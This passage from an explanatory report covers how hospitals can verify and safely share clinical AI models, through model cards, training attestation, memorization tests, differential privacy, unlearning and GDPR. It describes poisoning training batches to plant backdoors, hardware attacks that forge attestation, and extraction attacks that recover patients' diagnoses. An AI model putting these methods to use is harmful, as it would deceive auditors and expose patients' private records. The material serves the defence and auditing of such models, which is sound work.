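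These studies measure whether makers filled in the fields, which is much easier than measuring whether the entries were true. To check accuracy, researchers need the model and suitable patient records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports such a check. Epic's documents gave its sepsis model a score between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. In 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, the model scored 0.63, and at the alert level the researchers tested, it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic's figures may still have been accurate, because the researchers defined sepsis differently and studied different patients. But a hospital that had relied on the documents would have expected a much better model than it got.

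### Whether cards are worth having when senders may be wrong

A card takes little work to write if the maker kept good records. If the cards have fixed fields, B can compare several models' cards to see which makers tested for fairness or disclosed their training data. B can't rank the models by their results alone, because 92% on one hospital's patients may be worse than 90% on another's. A card also puts A's claims in writing, so A cannot later deny having made them.

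The main objection to model cards is that they are only as reliable as their authors, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged in their original proposal. Thakur and Khoury point out that whoever passes a model on can also change its card. The original maker's signature would expose such a change.

B can test some of the claims, and if A's figures hold up, B has some reason to think A is careful. I think this is weaker evidence for the untested claims than it seems, because different people may have done the work. The researcher who measured accuracy may have been meticulous while the software that removed patients' names failed on unusual spellings. A could then be honest and still give B a false statement about privacy.

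Independent laboratories could also do the testing, and CHAI planned a national network of them to check developers' claims. In an editorial that Fierce Healthcare quoted, Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, and Keith Woeltje called this about as feasible as "building a sandcastle on the beach during a category five hurricane". Even a well-funded laboratory would have B's problem with the training data unless A gave it access.

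The studies of documentation suggest that B is more likely to receive an incomplete card than a dishonest one. An empty field is harder to challenge than a false entry, because A has claimed nothing. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, for example, reports a conflict only if a maker names a parent model and the weights contradict that claim. B should ask A to answer every question on the card, and to write "unknown" where it doesn't know the answer. If A writes that it doesn't know whether its notes still contained patients' names, B can at least treat the weights as if they might reveal those names.

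## Attestation of how a model was trained and tested

Many entries on hospital A's model card describe events that hospital B did not see, such as which notes A trained on and how it tested the result. An attestation is a signed or cryptographically backed statement about such an event that B can at least partly check. The simplest kind records what A's own software reports. Others rely on a special processor, an auditor who repeats some of the training, or a mathematical proof. They differ in whom B must trust and in how much computing they require, which ranges from almost none to months.

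### Signed build records

Programmers already attest to how they build software. Under a framework called SLSA, each program comes with a record of what built it, with which settings and from which components (*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, 2026). In a related framework, in-toto, everyone in the production chain signs a statement about their own step, so a recipient can check that the output of each step was the input of the next. According to *Sentry* (2025), Google's Model Transparency initiative proposes using SLSA and Sigstore's signatures for models.

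A could keep separate records for removing names from the notes, for fine-tuning and for testing. The fine-tuning record would list hashes of the starting weights, the notes, the training program and the finished weights. If A's software filled in these hashes automatically, B could tell when A's card names T5-Base but the researcher started from Clinical-T5, because the hash of the starting weights would not match that of the published T5-Base.

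Making the record takes little work, since the software only has to hash some files and sign a list. But B must trust whoever controls A's computers, because an administrator could make the software sign false hashes. SLSA therefore grades records by how trustworthy the build process is, as *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) notes.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated and encrypted part of the machine that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign statements about the code inside. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, used an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) to attest the training and testing of language models. For A's fine-tuning, their method would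 work like this:

1. A starts a protected virtual machine containing the training software, and the processor hashes that software.
2. The software loads the base model, the notes and the settings, and hashes them as it reads them.
3. The software trains the model, and the GPU signs a separate statement that it is genuine and running in its protected mode.
4. The software hashes the finished weights, and the processor signs a statement that covers all the hashes.
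5. B checks the signatures against Intel's and NVIDIA's keys. It then compares the hashes with those of the software it approves, the base model it expects and the file it received.

Large datasets stay on an ordinary disk, and training reads them in random order. The software therefore hashes each record as it reads it and combines the hashes into a total that does not depend on their order. If somebody replaced or repeated a record, the total would change.

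Such a statement would let B confirm, without seeing the notes, that A used no other data in that training run. An auditor could not establish this even by reading all the listed notes. B would still have to trust the two manufacturers and whoever reviewed the training software, because a hash identifies a program without showing what it does.

Attestation added little to the measured training time. Fine-tuning an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, took 268.8 minutes with attestation and 268.3 without. Across three models and both ways of storing the data, attestation added at most 2.3%. Preparing a dataset took 60% longer with attestation when the records were on disk, because hashing a record took more than half as long as processing it. All these comparisons used a machine already in protected mode as the baseline, so they exclude any slowdown from the mode itself.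 Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work, as does *Atlas* (2025), a framework for signed records over a model's whole life. *Atlas* also does not yet support federated learning.

### Attacks on protected processors

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a small device that interferes with a server's memory and costs $159 in parts. An attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install the device. On Intel's current technology, TDX, the attacker can then run a rogue virtual machine that passes attestation as a trusted one. Earlier attacks on this generation of memory could only read data, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

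The researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing. Both companies had responded to similar attacks in October 2025 by saying that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks. This is a serious gap if A trains on its own servers, because A has physical access to the machine and its claim is the one B wants to check. If A rents a machine from a cloud company, a dishonest researcher at A would need help from somebody inside the data center.

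Some attacks don't need physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that can forge valid attestation reports on AMD's equivalent technology. Manufacturers can fix some flaws, so B should also check that the signed statement comes from a processor with current security updates.

### Property cards and attested tests

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proposed "property cards", in which a protected processor signs individual entries of a model card. One program measures the makeup of the training data, another trains the model and a third tests it. B's software accepts an entry only from a program that somebody has certified for that purpose. A could use this to support its claim that 52% of its patients were women.

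Attestation added at most 2.05% to the running time for a dataset's makeup, 0.32% for training, and 0.35% for accuracy. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 14.7 million weights. The prototype also runs on Intel's older SGX technology, which the company plans to phase out in favor of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model when its maker will not reveal the weights and the auditor will not reveal the test. Both check which software a protected machine is running before sending it their encrypted files. The machine runs the test, signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the test data, and publishes the statement in a public log.

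B has the weights but has not seen A's test patients. An attested test would let A show that the model caught 92% of allergies in a set of notes with a particular hash, without revealing the notes. It could also catch honest mistakes. If A's researcher tested one checkpoint and sent another, the hashes of the weights would not match. B still wouldn't know whether the test notes were typical or whether any test patients were also in the training data. A second attested program could count the patients who appear in both sets.

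Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on one of Amazon's protected machines, which had no GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU. Most of that ratio comes from the missing GPU, since the same number of processor cores cost $2.61 without protection. When Chantasantitam and colleagues attested a standard exam for language models on a protected GPU, the running time rose by only 1 to 13%, so cost is no longer a good reason to refuse an attested test of a model that fits on one GPU.

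### Repeating part of the training

An auditor can also check a training run by repeating some of it, which requires no special processor. In proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints and records the settings and the order of the data. The auditor picks a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. They should match except for small differences caused by rounding in the hardware.

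Researchers soon found ways to cheat proof of learning, which Duddu and colleagues consider easy to evade. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, add that it requires too many computing resources for large language models and misses small changes to the weights, which may be enough to plant a backdoor. Their alternative, Proof-of-Training-Steps, checks training one step at a time, where a step is one update of the weights from one batch of examples.

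The trainer reports the weights before and after the step, the batch and the settings. The auditor starts from the same weights, keeps the early layers fixed and repeats the update for only the last layer or layers. In a single step, the change to the last layer depends only on the starting weights, the batch and the settings, so fixing the other layers should make no difference. The auditor accepts the step if

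‖W_auditor − W_trainer‖ < ε

where each W contains the updated weights of the repeated layers, and the double bars denote the straight-line distance between the two sets. The auditor sets the threshold ε by running honest training several times and seeing how much the results vary.

Seddik and colleagues tested this on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. A dishonest trainer reported a clean batch but had poisoned some of the examples to plant a backdoor. For most of the models, repeating only the last layer was enough to detect the poisoning when it affected 10% of the batch. For Llama-3.2-1B, the last layer gave a clear signal only at 50%, although poisoning 10% was enough to make the backdoor work on about 56% of requests containing the trigger. Repeating a few more layers improved detection. Checking a step was up to three times faster than training it.

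An auditor can reduce the work further by checking a random sample of training steps, but may then miss a brief attack. An auditor who checks 5% of steps has a 92% chance of checking at least one poisoned step if the trainer poisoned 50 steps, but only a 5% chance if the trainer poisoned one.

The method requires the auditor to have the same hardware as the trainer, and it works poorly with the most common kind of adapter, which leaves the last layer unchanged. For hospitals, a bigger problem is that the auditor needs the training batches, which contain patients' notes. If B could have those batches, A might not have needed to send a model instead of data, so the auditor would probably have to be an independent body working inside A's secure research environment.

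### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement to another without revealing the information behind it. A could in principle use one to prove that it ran a particular training program on notes with a particular hash and got particular weights, while keeping the notes secret. B would have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not A's staff or a processor manufacturer.

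These proofs take a lot of computing because they must cover every calculation in every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems with a new one that proves a test result instead of the training.

| What the system proves | Model | Weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole training run | Logistic regression | about 1,000 | 10 minutes |
| A whole training run with differential privacy | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
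| One training step | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| One training step | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes |
| One test result | Four language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| One test result | Largest language model | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

At the speed in the table, proving 10,000 steps of training for VGG-11, an image model, would take 102 days. Proving the training of an adapter takes much less time because so few weights change. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times for adapters of 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on the adapter's size. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about two to four days. Checking the proof of a step took under 8 milliseconds on a laptop.

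Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving the training by proving only how the finished model performs. The auditor chooses a way of scoring the model, and the trainer publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them. The trainer runs the model and proves that

v = L(f_θ(S))

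where θ stands for the committed weights, S for the test texts, f_θ(S) for the model's outputs on them, L for the scoring rule and v for the score. Checking the proof takes less than half a second.

The times for language models are less reliable than the others in the table. Liang and colleagues measured the main parts of the calculation separately, on made-up inputs, and added the times. Each total is for a text of 512 tokens, roughly a page, and excludes the two to three and a half minutes needed to commit to the smaller models' weights. The proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights.

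B has the weights, so it can run the test itself. Proof of the test's result is more useful to a customer with black-box access, or to a hospital that is deciding whether to sign a contract and has not yet received the file.

### What institutions already use

Developers use signed build records for ordinary software, and the code-hosting service GitHub supports them. Institutions also use hardware attestation for live services. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp uses it. The flaw it describes could let an attacker redirect a user's connection to a compromised machine even after the user's software had verified a genuine one. This flaw concerns live connections, not signed records of past training.

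The systems described above for attesting training and tests are research prototypes, as are those for repeating training steps and for zero-knowledge proofs. Hardware attestation seems the closest to practical for hospitals, because Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure already support protected GPUs. A would still need people to set up the software, and B would need someone to review it. For now, I think B should ask for an automatically generated build record, and also for an attested test if the decision to use the model depends on A's accuracy figure.

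### Is an attested model a safe model?

The argument that an attested model is safe holds only if the attestation is genuine, the training data and methods were sound, the tests covered the important risks, and B runs the model that A attested. Even if the attestation is genuine, the other conditions can fail.

A hash identifies the training data but does not show that the data are accurate or free of tampering. If somebody slipped poisoned notes into A's records before training, A would hash them along with the rest, and every later check would pass. Proof-of-Training-Steps would not detect the poisoning either. It detects when a trainer used a different batch from the one reported, but an auditor who repeats a step with a poisoned batch gets the same poisoned weights.

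A hash also does not show that A had the right to use the notes. Duddu and colleagues rely on outside certifiers to confirm where data came from, because no program can establish this from the files alone. If A did use notes unlawfully, the attestation could become good evidence against A.

A processor can attest that A ran a program to remove names, but the program may have missed some. Duddu and colleagues make the same point about differential privacy, a method of limiting what a model reveals about any one person. Attestation can confirm that the trainer used the method, but not that the software implemented it correctly.

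An attested test result covers only what the test measured. Schnabl and colleagues used their prototype to attest that a model gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases on one set of prompts, but B learns nothing from that about missed allergies. Like any test, an attested one can also miss a backdoor. If the auditor chooses the test after the trainer has committed to the weights, the trainer can't tailor the model to it, but the auditor still has to think of the right test. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety, provenance or fitness for a particular use.

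Once B fine-tunes the model, A's attestation and model card will describe only the original model, not the version B uses. B could attest to its own fine-tuning and testing, and link the new attestation to A's using the hash of the starting weights.

For most models already in circulation, nobody can now produce the training records. Thakur and Khoury point out that proof of learning needs records from the time of training, which existing checkpoints lack. Hardware attestation has the same limitation, because a processor cannot sign a statement about a run it did not carry out. A can still attest new tests of an old model and its own fine-tuning of an old base model. For everything before the fine-tuning, B has only the base model's documentation and whatever it can learn from the weights.

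## What patient data the weights retain

In the hypothetical case, a patient of hospital A finds her diagnosis in one of the model's outputs. The weights may have stored part of her record, or the model may have inferred the diagnosis from other facts in the prompt. Researchers who have the training records can often tell which happened. Hospital B doesn't have them, so it usually can't confirm a leak or rule one out. Hospital A can limit what the weights retain by adding noise during training, though this reduces the model's accuracy. The only reliable way to remove one patient's data later is to retrain the model without it.

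### Memorizing a patient and reasoning about one

A model memorizes a record when its weights store details of that particular record, as opposed to patterns that many records share. Researchers look for memorization by attacking the model in several ways:

- Extraction makes the model reproduce its training text. An attacker might type the first lines of a note and see whether the model continues with the rest.
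- Membership inference works out whether a person's record was in the training data. If everyone in the training data had breast cancer, membership alone reveals a diagnosis.
- Attribute inference starts from some facts about a person and uses the model to work out another, such as whether she has HIV.

Successful attribute inference doesn't prove that the model memorized anything, because doctors use medical models to infer one fact about a patient from others. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's record by generating further medical codes. One record included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in more than 30% of its continuations. The researchers regard this as reasonable medical inference because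 they consider low counts common in people with HIV. Another record described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who went to the emergency department and left soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, although nothing in the record clearly pointed to it, and the researchers flagged the case for further tests. Even here the model may have learned a general pattern, because heavy drinkers fall more often.

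In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) call memorization beneficial when a model recalls a clinical guideline, uninformative when it repeats a standard disclaimer, and harmful when it reproduces a patient's details. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, without removing identifiers. When they prompted the model with the beginnings of those records, its outputs contained 3,192 identifiers from the originals, including 901 names.

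Li and colleagues found these identifiers with detection software and checked each one by hand. They then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the records and found 30 identifiers the software had missed, plus 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use. A hospital that relies on similar software to clean its notes before training would probably miss some of the same things.

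A also can't avoid memorization just by choosing when to stop training. In the Yale experiment, memorization had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while accuracy on new patients kept improving until the seventh.

B's own fine-tuning won't reliably erase what A's model memorized either. Li and colleagues compared Meditron-7B, a medical language model, before and after further training on other medical tasks. Of the passages from the original training text that at least one version reproduced, both versions reproduced between 50% and 87%, depending on the text and the length of the prompt. The passages came from published guidelines and abstracts, so the figures for patients' notes could differ. But if A started from Clinical-T5, B should assume that some text from the Boston notes may have survived two rounds of fine-tuning.

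### An attack that starts from an appointment reminder

The Yale test assumed an attacker who already had part of a patient's note, which few people have. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, asked what people with less information could learn. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general model with 9 billion weights, on three passes through 378,035 identifiable notes from 2019 to 2025. The notes were about 26,948 patients of 192 small family practices.

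The researchers then prompted the model to write a note about a particular patient, giving it different amounts of information. They checked whether the note revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion and HIV. They removed from the prompts any medicines that would reveal the diagnosis, and left out patients whose note fragments mentioned it.

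The test used 400 patients for each diagnosis. Half had been in the training data and half had not, and about 50% of each half had the diagnosis. The groups were similar in age, sex and number of notes. Better results for patients in the training data suggested memorization. If the model did equally well on the other patients, it was probably inferring the diagnosis from the prompt.

The table gives results as AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows how much higher the AUROC was for patients in the training data than for unseen patients.

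| What the attacker knows | Who might know it | Average AUROC | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | An acquaintance | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | An acquaintance | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus some medicines | A pharmacist or family carer | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice | Billing staff, or anyone who sees an appointment reminder | 0.74 | 0.22 |
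| The same, plus the reason for the visit | Someone with part of a leaked note | 0.72 | under 0.22 |
| The same, plus the history of the illness | Someone with more of a leaked note | 0.71 | under 0.22 |

An attacker who knew only public facts about a patient could learn almost nothing, but one who knew the details on an appointment reminder could recover some diagnoses well. With those details, AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. For patients the model was not trained on, it was about 0.62 and 0.50, so memorization accounts for most of the model's success on abortion and all of it on HIV.

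These scores cover only the outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, only about a third of outputs mentioned abortion or HIV at all, so an attacker would often learn nothing. When the model attributed HIV to a patient from appointment details, it was right every time. But nearly half of the patients in that test had HIV, compared with 0.9% of those in the training data. In an ordinary group of patients, even a few false positives would make such a disclosure less reliable.

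When the model was given the appointment details, 95.9% of its outputs also contained at least one run of 30 or more tokens copied from that patient's notes. Those outputs drew on 2.81 different notes on average, so details of one visit could bring up text from other visits.

Much of the copied text was harmless. About 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes, and 36% of the copied tokens came from the templates doctors use to fill in notes, such as a line saying that the patient reports no chest pain. A test that counts every copied word as a privacy breach would therefore exaggerate the harm. But doctors also often paste text from one visit's note into the next, which can increase the risk because models tend to memorize repeated text. Of the revealing passages specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes.

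Ronaghi and colleagues designed the study to show an upper bound on the harm. They trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis and left the names in. They also tested the model without the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, and that training might have suppressed some of the copying. The results therefore don't estimate the leakage rate of a typical hospital model, nor do they set a mathematical limit, because a larger model or a better attack could reveal more.

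A model trained on a smaller data set can still leak personal details. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added invented personal details to real medical questions from an online forum and fine-tuned models on the result. An attacker who knew only a person's name could recover some email addresses and home cities. Larger models generally leaked more. Standard software used to remove personal details before training left some identifiers in place and mislabelled medicine quantities as dates of birth.

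### Weaker leakage from coded records

EHRMamba2 leaked much less. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues trained it on de-identified records from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. These records consist of standardized codes for diagnoses, medicines and laboratory results, with no free text. The researchers ran six tests:

| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Gave the model part of a record and compared its continuation with the real one | Longer prompts gave closer matches, but the closest were mostly routine laboratory tests |
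| Sensitivity | Removed codes for a stigmatized condition and checked whether the model generated one | AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62 from age alone, and 0.72 to 0.75 from the first 50 codes |
| Probing | Trained a classifier to find such conditions in the model's internal representation of a patient | AUROC of 0.50 to 0.57 |
| Membership | Compared the model's confidence on training records and unseen records | No significant difference |
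| Perturbation | Changed the patient's age to see whether a sensitive prediction disappeared | Predictions in the main examples held for patients of similar age |
| Subgroups | Repeated the tests on patients with rare codes and patients over 85 | No memorized cases among the over-85s, but two rare codes needed a closer look |

The sensitivity test most closely resembles the attack on the family-practice model, but it had no matched group of unseen patients. Some of the rise to 0.75 must come from ordinary medical inference, since 50 codes describe much of a person's health. Even with 50 codes, the model generated a sensitive condition in more than 30% of its continuations for only 2 to 11% of the patients who had one.

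The researchers checked the perturbation test on a toy model in which they had planted a memorized pattern. The model produced a rare code every time it saw the original sequence, but only about 2.5% of the time after they changed the first item. The test can therefore detect at least a simple case of memorization. Real results are harder to interpret. EHRMamba2 predicted alcohol abuse less often for older patients, but because age is medically relevant, this may be a correct general pattern rather than memorization.

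The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one model leaked more. Only the family-practice model's training data included names and free text, and the studies also used different kinds of models and different attacks. I suspect the free text matters most, because a sequence of codes can't contain a name or an unusual sentence. A trained its model on free-text notes, so B should give more weight to the family-practice results.

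### Ranking leaks by what an attacker needs and gets

An output that reveals HIV status to anyone who asks is more dangerous than one that reveals a normal blood test to the patient's own doctor. In August 2026, Tonekaboni and colleagues proposed a framework for such comparisons in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*. It places each leak on two axes:

- The first axis is the information an attacker needs to start with. It runs from nothing about a particular patient to information that can be linked to one, such as a medicine list or a social media post.
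- The second is the information the model reveals. It runs from details that could identify someone when combined with other sources, such as a brain scan without a name, to details that identify a person directly.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a user asks an image generator for a brain scan and gets a near-copy of a real patient's scan. The user needs no prior information about the patient, but the scan has no name on it. In another scenario, a researcher who already has a tissue slide from a known patient uses a model's response to infer that the patient was in a breast cancer training set. This attack requires much more prior information and reveals only that the patient was in the training set, but that is enough to disclose her cancer.

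What an attacker must already know and what the model reveals suggest how to respond to a leak. If the attacker needs no information about the patient, the developer should test more broadly and restrict access more tightly. If the model reveals names or very sensitive facts, the developer should also monitor it more closely. The attack using appointment details is an intermediate case for access restrictions, because many people could see a reminder but most strangers could not. However, nearly every employee of B who uses the model would know such details about some patients.

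The framework is qualitative, so two hospitals could classify the same leak differently, and its creators say developers still lack clear criteria for when a leak requires action. They also warn against relying on filters that block suspicious outputs, because the memorized information remains in the weights and anyone who has them can run the model without the filter. Whether such weights are legally personal data is a separate question.

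### Why hospital B can't confirm a leak

Suppose B prompts the model for a discharge summary and gets one about a named 54-year-old woman with a rare cancer. She may be A's patient, or the model may have invented her. A plausible name and a consistent history don't show which is true, because the model learned to generate plausible notes. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out in the August 2026 paper that language models can also produce text that closely matches a real document they never trained on.

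Ronaghi and colleagues could identify memorized text because they had the notes. They searched each patient's notes for matching passages, then searched the whole training set to find which were unique to that patient. They also knew which patients the model had never seen. B has none of this. It can send the suspicious summary to A, which can check it against its records, but B must rely on A's answer. Until A replies, B should handle the summary as if the woman were real.

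A test that finds no leaks is also hard to interpret. If B collects 1,000 outputs from one kind of prompt and recognizes no leaks, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of outputs from such prompts contain a leak it would recognize. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts. Someone who tested the family-practice model using only public facts would have recovered diagnoses at close to chance level, and might have approved a model that could reveal HIV status from an appointment reminder.

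Better attacks can also recover more from the same model. Furukawa and Oprea changed how they searched through the model's likely answers and recovered personal details that standard search methods had missed. Their method needs the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which B and anyone else with a copy of the weights can read.

It would make more sense for A to run the tests, because A has the notes and can compare patients inside and outside the training set. B could ask for an attested result to be sure that A tested the weights it sent. These tests differ from the disclosure checks that a secure research environment may require before it releases a model.

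A could also add canaries, which are invented patient records, to the training data. If A gave B the canaries, B could test the model for memorization without seeing any real notes. A model that reproduced an invented patient would probably reproduce some real ones. If the model reproduced none of the canaries, B would still know only that its attack had failed, though it would at least have known what to look for. The canaries would have to closely resemble real notes, and A would have to keep the model from learning false medical information from them.

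### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a guarantee against every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented. It requires the training procedure to produce nearly the same range of results whether or not any one record is in the data. Formally, a procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

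Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one record can change the probability that training produces any given model, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. The parameter δ is a small allowance for cases in which this limit fails, often set around 0.00001.

Developers usually achieve this by changing the training process. For each training example, the software computes how the example would change the weights, and shrinks that change if it exceeds a fixed limit. It then sums the changes for a batch of examples and adds random noise to the total. The limit prevents any single example from moving the weights far, and the noise hides most of the effect the example still has.

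Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain patient was in A's training data, which is odds of 1 to 99. The attacker then studies the weights. Ignoring δ, Bayes' rule gives

new odds ≤ e^ε × old odds

With ε = 1, the new odds are at most 2.718 × 1/99, or about 0.027, which is a probability of 2.7%. With ε = 3, the limit is 17%. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the odds can reach 30 to 1, a probability of about 97%. These limits apply to the best possible attack, and real attacks usually reveal much less. Still, a guarantee that allows an attacker's certainty to rise from 1% to 97% offers little protection by itself. *DP-CARE*, which describes a classifier for mental-health posts, gives 1 to 8 as the usual range of ε in comparable work on health and language, so a model within that range can still have a weak guarantee.

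B also needs to know what A counted as one record. If the guarantee covers a single note, a patient with several notes has less protection, because in the worst case the ε values add up. With ε = 1 per note, the guarantee for a patient with 14 notes, the average in the family-practice data, weakens to ε = 14. The attacker's certainty could then rise from 1% to more than 99.9%. A should therefore make the guarantee cover all of a patient's notes together.

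The guarantee also covers only training done with differential privacy. If A fine-tuned Clinical-T5 this way, the guarantee would protect A's patients but not the Boston patients. Even a perfect guarantee would not prevent the model from making ordinary medical inferences about people, including those whose records were not in its training data.

B can't read ε from the weights, so it has to rely on A's statement or on an attestation of the training. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is official guidance on such statements from NIST, the US standards agency. It gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database. B should ask A for ε and δ, the unit they protect, and the stages of training they cover.

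### What the protection costs in accuracy

How much accuracy a model loses when trained with differential privacy depends heavily on its starting weights. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained models to find abnormalities in chest X-rays, using 591,884 images from five datasets. Models that started from weights trained on labeled everyday photographs had an average AUROC of 0.846 without differential privacy and 0.668 with ε of at most 1. Models that started from weights trained on other chest X-rays fell only from 0.871 to 0.821. Raising the limit on ε to 9 improved the 0.821 by only about 0.01, so developers with good starting weights may have little reason to accept a weak privacy guarantee.

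But those starting weights came from other patients' X-rays, which had no privacy protection. When the researchers applied differential privacy to both stages of training, AUROC was 0.772 at the strictest privacy setting, still better than when training started from photographs.

Clinical text has proved harder to train on privately. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained models with a billion weights to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned codes. The model trained without differential privacy scored 0.52, while the best private models scored 0.33 at ε = 6 and 0.26 at ε = 2. I think most hospitals would find that loss too large to accept.

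Dufour and Duncan also tried membership inference. Their attack scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on the private models, no better than guessing, and ε made no visible difference. But it scored only 0.57 on the model without privacy, so its failure on the private models is weak evidence that they were safe, and the mathematical guarantee is the better reason to trust them.

For a medical chat model, *PrivMedChat* (2026) reports a smaller loss in performance from private fine-tuning. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better, was 37.3 before fine-tuning, 20.0 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 24.3 to 25.3 after private fine-tuning. The private models kept most of the improvement, although perplexity does not measure whether the medical advice was correct.

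Average accuracy can hide larger losses for some groups of patients. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* points out that the noise may harm accuracy more for groups with few patients in the data. In Dufour and Duncan's test, private models generally did worse on rarer diagnoses. This trade-off is awkward because patients with rare diagnoses are among the easiest to identify and have the most to gain from privacy.

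### Removing a patient afterwards

A patient of A may withdraw her consent after B has received the weights. A can delete her notes, but this does not change a model already trained on them. The sure way to remove their influence is to retrain without them, starting from a checkpoint that never used them. Machine unlearning methods are meant to achieve a similar result with less computation by adjusting the existing weights.

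None of these methods yet offers the certainty of retraining. *REMEDI* (2026), which tests unlearning on hospital records, describes the exact removal of one patient's data as intractable and notes that retraining takes a lot of computing. A model may also retain information that it no longer reveals in its answers. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026), Goel, Ritter and Gurevych found that a simple classifier could still recover information about the "forgotten" data from a model's internal representations. The more of this information remained, the more vulnerable the model tended to be to known attacks that reconstruct training data.

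Making a model forget individual patients can also weaken its knowledge of others with the same condition. *AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) found this when it tested four common unlearning methods using questions based on 8,820 patient notes. A hospital that used unlearning to honor one patient's request would therefore need to repeat its accuracy tests, especially for patients with the same condition.

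B would have trouble checking that unlearning worked. Goel and colleagues compared the model before and after unlearning, using the data it was supposed to forget. B might have both versions of the model, but it should not have the patient's notes, and A would have little justification for sending them just after she had asked for their removal.

Even if A retrained its model, B would still have to delete the model it fine-tuned from the old weights, obtain the new weights, and repeat its own fine-tuning and tests. Any hospital that received a copy from B would have to do the same. There is much less work if A used its notes only to train an adapter. A can then retrain only the adapter, though B must still replace every copy of the old adapter and every model into which it merged one.

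## When model weights count as personal data

If hospital A sends model weights to hospital B and somebody can extract a patient's record from them, A may have disclosed that record even though it sent no patient records. A would then need a lawful reason to send the weights, B would need one to keep them, and in Europe patients could ask either hospital to delete their data. European regulators have disagreed about whether weights can contain personal data, and the US rules on de-identifying health records were not written with models in mind.

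### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous information. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to use the data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, applied these definitions to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. In response to a question from the Irish authority about models trained on personal data, the EDPB said that such models are not always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and information can relate to a person even if nobody can read it directly.

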